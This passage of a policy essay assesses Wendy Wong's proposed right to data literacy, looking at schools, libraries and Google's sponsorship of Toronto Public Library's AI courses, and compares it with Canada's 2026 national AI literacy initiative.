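In her 2023 interview, Wong said that governments must also put "social and political constraints on how data are collected and used." She would regulate data rather than algorithms, because algorithms depend on data and regulating data effectively regulates them too. That reasoning goes too far, since a landlord and a hospital could use the same lawful record for very different purposes. But limits on collection would protect people whether or not they had taken a data literacy course.

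Good teaching could reduce the problem too. Yates and Carmi recommend that courses tell people what rights they have and how to complain. They also warn teachers not to simply frighten people, and they recognize that people can't just stop using Facebook.

Wong could also point out that a human right to education places duties mainly on governments, so a right to data literacy would oblige a state to teach people rather than blame them for not learning. This reply is fair to individuals, but a government could fully meet its duty, at public expense, while the companies that collect data carried on as before. Wong's proposal would be stronger if it also required data collectors to tell people how they have been classified and what decisions followed, because a tenant who had learned about screening scores in school could then find out her own.

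## Who would teach it: schools, libraries and Canada's 2026 AI strategy

A government that accepted a duty to teach data literacy would still have to decide who would teach it. In her Next Big Idea Club summary, Wong suggests community programs, schools and public libraries. She also wants to change how universities train engineers and data scientists, though she calls this "outside of data literacy." Canada is a useful test case because in June 2026 its government promised free AI literacy training for everyone and named public libraries as partners.

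### Community programs, schools and engineering courses

Community programs could expand soonest because some already exist, but in the summary Wong doesn't name any or say what participants went on to do. The programs also reach only people who live nearby and have time to attend. In their 2023 article, Kindarji and Wong called Canada's digital literacy programs patchy. They said libraries and community groups did most of the work, with too little money and too few ways to share what they had learned.

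Schools reach nearly every child, including those whose parents would never sign up for a class. They can return to a subject every year, so a ten-year-old might learn what a phone records and a fifteen-year-old how a company makes predictions from it. But Wong concedes that rewriting curricula takes time. A child who started school in 2026 won't be old enough to vote until the late 2030s, and a new curriculum wouldn't reach adults who have already left school. In Canada, the provinces and territories also run the schools, so the federal government can't add a subject on its own.

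Wong's models are Estonia and Finland. Kindarji and Wong reported that both countries had made digital literacy part of the core curriculum, and that children learned to code from a young age and took courses on media and disinformation. In her summary, Wong describes Estonia as the leader in data literacy. Both countries show that such teaching can be compulsory, but coding and spotting disinformation are closer to digital literacy than to the data literacy Wong wants. A student could do both well without knowing what a video doorbell records or who can obtain the footage. Wong also offers no evidence that Estonians and Finns have more say over data than other Europeans, which is the result she cares about most. Both accounts are weak evidence of how either country teaches AI now, because they date from 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old.

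Changing how engineers are trained would reach far fewer people, but one engineer's decision can affect millions. Someone decided how closely a criminal record had to match Samantha Johnson before the software attributed it to her. An engineer who had learned to ask what happens to people with common names might have set a stricter standard. Universities could probably change their courses faster than a country can change its schools, though people already working in the industry would miss out. Engineers would also still have to follow their employers' priorities, and a screening company may worry more about missing a real conviction than about reporting a false one. Wong is right to keep this reform separate from the right to data literacy, because better training could improve data systems without giving anyone outside the company a say in them.

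### Why Wong wants libraries to do it

Because curricula change slowly, Wong proposes funding libraries in the meantime. She argues that libraries already help people learn to read and that they reach much of society. They also suit adults, who can walk in without enrolling. Toronto Public Library, for example, has 100 branches and about 1.1 million registered cardholders, and people visited its branches 13.4 million times in 2024, according to the Toronto Auditor General's *Cybersecurity Audit of Toronto Public Library*.

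Far fewer people take a class. The library's main AI course is a four-week study group led by a librarian. Rickwood (2025) reports in *Check This Out* that seven groups were running in June 2025 and that in-person groups generally had around 15 members. Online groups can be somewhat larger, but even with 25 people each, the seven groups would have taught only 175 people at a time. The groups were often full, so a lack of places, rather than of interest, limited enrollment. Members included teachers, professors, retirees and young professionals from human resources and marketing. Few of them sound like the people in the UK survey who used the internet least and knew least about data. Librarians would probably have to go to where those people are, such as housing offices or job centers, which costs more than opening a classroom.

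Wong has made her case to librarians. Her website lists a talk at the Canadian Urban Libraries Council's conference in April 2025 and a panel on privacy and public trust at the Toronto library's Digital Expo that October. The British Columbia Library Association could offer her November talk to library workers for free because the province paid for it.

In October 2025 the federal government held a month-long consultation on its next AI strategy. That month Wong and Kindarji published an opinion article in the *Montreal Gazette* headlined "Canada's AI strategy must not leave citizens behind." The Federation of Ontario Public Libraries also lobbied, urging library leaders across the country to respond and giving them wording to use (*Reaching ALL Public Libraries*, 2025). One of its suggested answers was that libraries could help Canadians gain the technical and critical thinking skills to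 compete in an "AI-enriched economy" (*Survey Questions and Key Messages*, 2025). That was a sensible way to appeal to the department responsible for industry. But if libraries win money by promising job skills, they will have to spend much of it on teaching them, and Wong's kind of data literacy may get whatever time is left.

### Google's money in Toronto

Wong wants public funding for libraries, but Google paid for the Toronto library's AI program through a C$13 million fund it created for AI training at four organizations. Wong names Google among the powerful data collectors that people need to stand up to. Its support for library teaching creates a conflict of interest, because Google gains when more people use AI products and could lose if people learned to demand limits on data collection.

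A petition on the Canadian campaigning site Leadnow, *Get Artifical Intelligence and Big Tech OUT of the Toronto Public Library!* (2026), puts Google's grant at $2.3 million over two years. That is about 0.4% a year of the library's $269 million operating budget, so Google has little power over the library as a whole, but it has much more over the AI program. In December 2024, Toronto Public Library staff asked the board to approve the deal in *Sponsorship for TPL AI Upskilling Initiative* (2024), saying it would provide "the necessary funding" to deliver the program. They also recommended releasing the sponsor's name only after the negotiations and a public announcement, which gave residents little chance to object beforehand.

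Google influences the program most directly through the teaching material. The Toronto Public Library's study groups work through Google AI Essentials, the company's own course, and the library also offers a limited number of free places to people who want to take it alone. Ab Velasco, who runs the program, told Rickwood that staff are open about risks, including privacy, and teach people to check what AI produces. But a librarian who follows a company's course starts with the topics the company chose. Google has much more reason to teach people to write better prompts than to teach them to campaign for limits on the data it collects.

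The Toronto Public Library has included critics in its events. Its *2025 AI Summit*, which Google's charitable arm supported, had a talk on how people can go from consuming AI to participating in decisions about it. The theme of its 2026 *Digital Expo* was "AI & Democracy." Wong's panel was at the 2025 expo, which the Urban Libraries Council's *AI Upskilling Initiative* lists among the program's achievements. But an evening talk gives people less practice than a four-week course.

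The Urban Libraries Council, an association of library systems, also reports that 95% of survey respondents felt more confident using AI tools. That figure doesn't measure whether they learned what those tools record about them. The library planned to finish a formal evaluation in 2026, which would be more useful if it tested knowledge as well as confidence.

The petition asks the library to refuse any new or renewed AI funding from big technology companies once the grant ends. It also asks the library to teach people about AI's privacy and surveillance risks, which is closer to Wong's data literacy than a course on using Google's tools. The petition had only 100 signatures on November 16, 2026, though it gained most of them in a single evening. Gokhale (2018) had already argued in *In Libraries We Trust* that Toronto should make the public library, rather than Google, its core institution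 of trust.

Refusing the money without replacing it would probably leave Toronto with less teaching of any kind. It would be better for the library to write its own course, or for a public body to pay for one that every library could use. Canada's new strategy seemed to make that possible.

### What "AI for All" promises

The federal government published *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, subtitled "AI for All," on June 4, 2026. The strategy relies on an international study by the accounting firm KPMG and the University of Melbourne, which ranked Canada 44th of 47 countries on AI training and literacy and 42nd on trust in AI systems. Only 24% of Canadians said they had received any AI training. These literacy figures are based on self-reported training, knowledge and skill, so they are a poor guide to whether Canadians understand how companies use data about them.

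The strategy's response is a National AI Literacy Initiative. The strategy describes public libraries and community organizations as "natural partners" for bringing AI literacy to every community, especially rural, remote and northern ones. In June the initiative had no budget of its own, as the Cultural Policy Hub's *Canada's National AI Strategy* noted. The government supplied one in September, when it announced more specific plans and a $13 million partnership with the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), a research institute in Edmonton.

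| Audience | Promise in June 2026 | Plans since September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Post-secondary students | Reach 1 million | A free three-hour course for up to 1 million |
| Schoolteachers | Train more than 3,000 | Free online training for 50,000 by 2031 |
| General public | Entry-level training, with public libraries as partners | A 90-minute course, first through community organizations and later online for anyone |

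If Amii spent all $13 million on the students and teachers, it would have only about $12 for each. That may be enough to put lessons on a website, since online courses cost little to extend to one more person. It would not pay for many librarians to give in-person help to people who struggle with websites.

The new target for teachers is also less ambitious than it looks. Amii (2026) reported in September that it had already trained more than 6,600 teachers through professional development, over twice the June target, so that target was either very easy to meet or counted something narrower.

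Libraries became less prominent as the plans developed. The Government of Canada's September announcement (2026) refers to "community partners", which may include libraries, but it doesn't mention libraries or set aside money for them. After the strategy came out, Digital Moment told community organizations on its *National AI Literacy Initiative* (2026) page that they still had a chance to influence how the government carried it out.

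Amii planned to launch the public course on December 4, 2026. The AI minister, Evan Solomon, told a podcast that it would be for "every single Canadian" that month, according to BetaKit's *Minister says Canada’s national AI literacy training will go live next month* (2026). According to the government's announcement, though, community organizations would offer the course first, and Amii would use their feedback before opening it to everyone.

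The partnership does not remove the conflict of interest that arose in Toronto, either. Amii is another of the four organizations that Google's fund supports. The funding is for teaching basic AI skills to post-secondary students, who are also the audience for the government's three-hour course. Nobody has shown that Google influenced the government's courses, but Canada could reassure people fairly cheaply by having someone independent of both Google and Amii review the lessons.

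### Using AI or having a say over data

The government wants Canadians to learn about AI mainly so that they will use it, whereas Wong wants people to have a say over data. The government's strategy argues that people must trust AI before they will use it, and must use it before they can benefit. It calls low literacy and low trust "the binding constraints" on adoption. The government aims to raise the share of businesses using AI from 12% to 60% by 2034.

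These aims overlap in the classroom. Amii says the public course will explain how AI works, cover risks such as bias and loss of privacy, and help people use AI "on your own terms." The 90-minute course is long enough to explain Wong's main point about ChatGPT, that people chose its data and programmed its algorithms, but probably too short to teach people how to make a dataset. Amii doesn't mention teaching them how to challenge a decision or organize with others in its description.

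The aims conflict when learning makes people more suspicious. A tenant who finds out how screening scores work may trust them less, with good reason. Wong could count that as a success, but it would be a failure for a government that measured its course by trust and adoption. The government could serve both aims by instead testing whether people can tell a reliable AI system from an unreliable one.

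The government's strategy also says that Canadians should be "informed participants" with a meaningful voice in public debates about AI. In BetaKit's *Q&A* (2026), Amii's chief executive, Cam Linke, presented the initiative as a matter of agency and said literacy could help Canadians have difficult discussions about AI. But the actions the strategy lists under foundational literacy are mostly courses, teaching kits, job-matching software and AI agents for students. None of them gives people a formal role in decisions about data. The 2025 consultation, which drew more than 11,000 submissions, came closest to doing so, but it ended before most of the promised teaching began.

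The Canadian Teachers' Federation (2026) said the government's literacy initiative put AI adoption before safety. Cynthia Khoo, a senior fellow at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, argued that the strategy leaves individuals to protect themselves, according to the lab's *Canada Finally Has a National AI Strategy. Experts Hate It* (2026).

Wong's criticism is broader. She wants governance to come before adoption, and she argues in her 2026 article on the strategy that Canadians already have more than enough AI in their lives. She points to the funding for the two pillars meant to protect and empower Canadians: $50 million for AI safety, $80 million for upskilling and job search, and $50 million for creative workers. The total is $180 million, about 8% of the strategy's $2.3 billion, and adding the $13 million for literacy would barely change that share. Although Wong has spent years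 promoting libraries and literacy, she mentions neither libraries nor the literacy initiative.

Spending is an imperfect measure of the government's commitment, because a privacy law costs much less than a supercomputer. In the strategy, the government promises to write a fundamental right to privacy into consumer law and give people more control over their personal data. If Parliament passed a strong version of this law, that could do more for Wong's cause than spending another $100 million on training. But the strategy has few details about what data collectors would have to stop doing, so Wong has reason to ask what protections people will get.

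Wong also objects that the strategy treats data as a "strategic national asset" even when the data are about people. The government uses the phrase for energy and agricultural data too, where her objection has less force. But it plans to start with health, and has set aside $200 million for two programs that would link health data and make more use of hospital records. It promises strong privacy protections and expects the work to improve care. It also wants Canadian companies to build products with the data, but it describes no role for patients in deciding which companies may do so, and teaching patients data literacy would not by itself give them one.

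### A program or an entitlement?

If data literacy were a human right, people could complain when they did not get it. Canada's initiative offers them a course but gives them no grounds to complain if they can't take it. Someone in a northern town where no organization offers the course can only wait for the online version, and someone without a reliable internet connection may wait longer. A later government could cancel the initiative as easily as this one created it. But Canada has ratified the Covenant, so if the UN committee interpreted the right to education to include data literacy, Canada would have to report on its progress and justify deliberate cuts. The federal government would also have to answer for provinces that did nothing, which might push it to deal with the divided jurisdiction that Kindarji and Wong complained about.

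An advantage of the initiative is that the government could start it without waiting for a UN committee to agree. It could also become the basis for a right if the government guaranteed access and paid libraries to teach people who can't learn online. But because Wong hasn't said how much a person is entitled to learn, a government could fully accept the right she proposes and offer the same 90-minute course as proof that it had complied.
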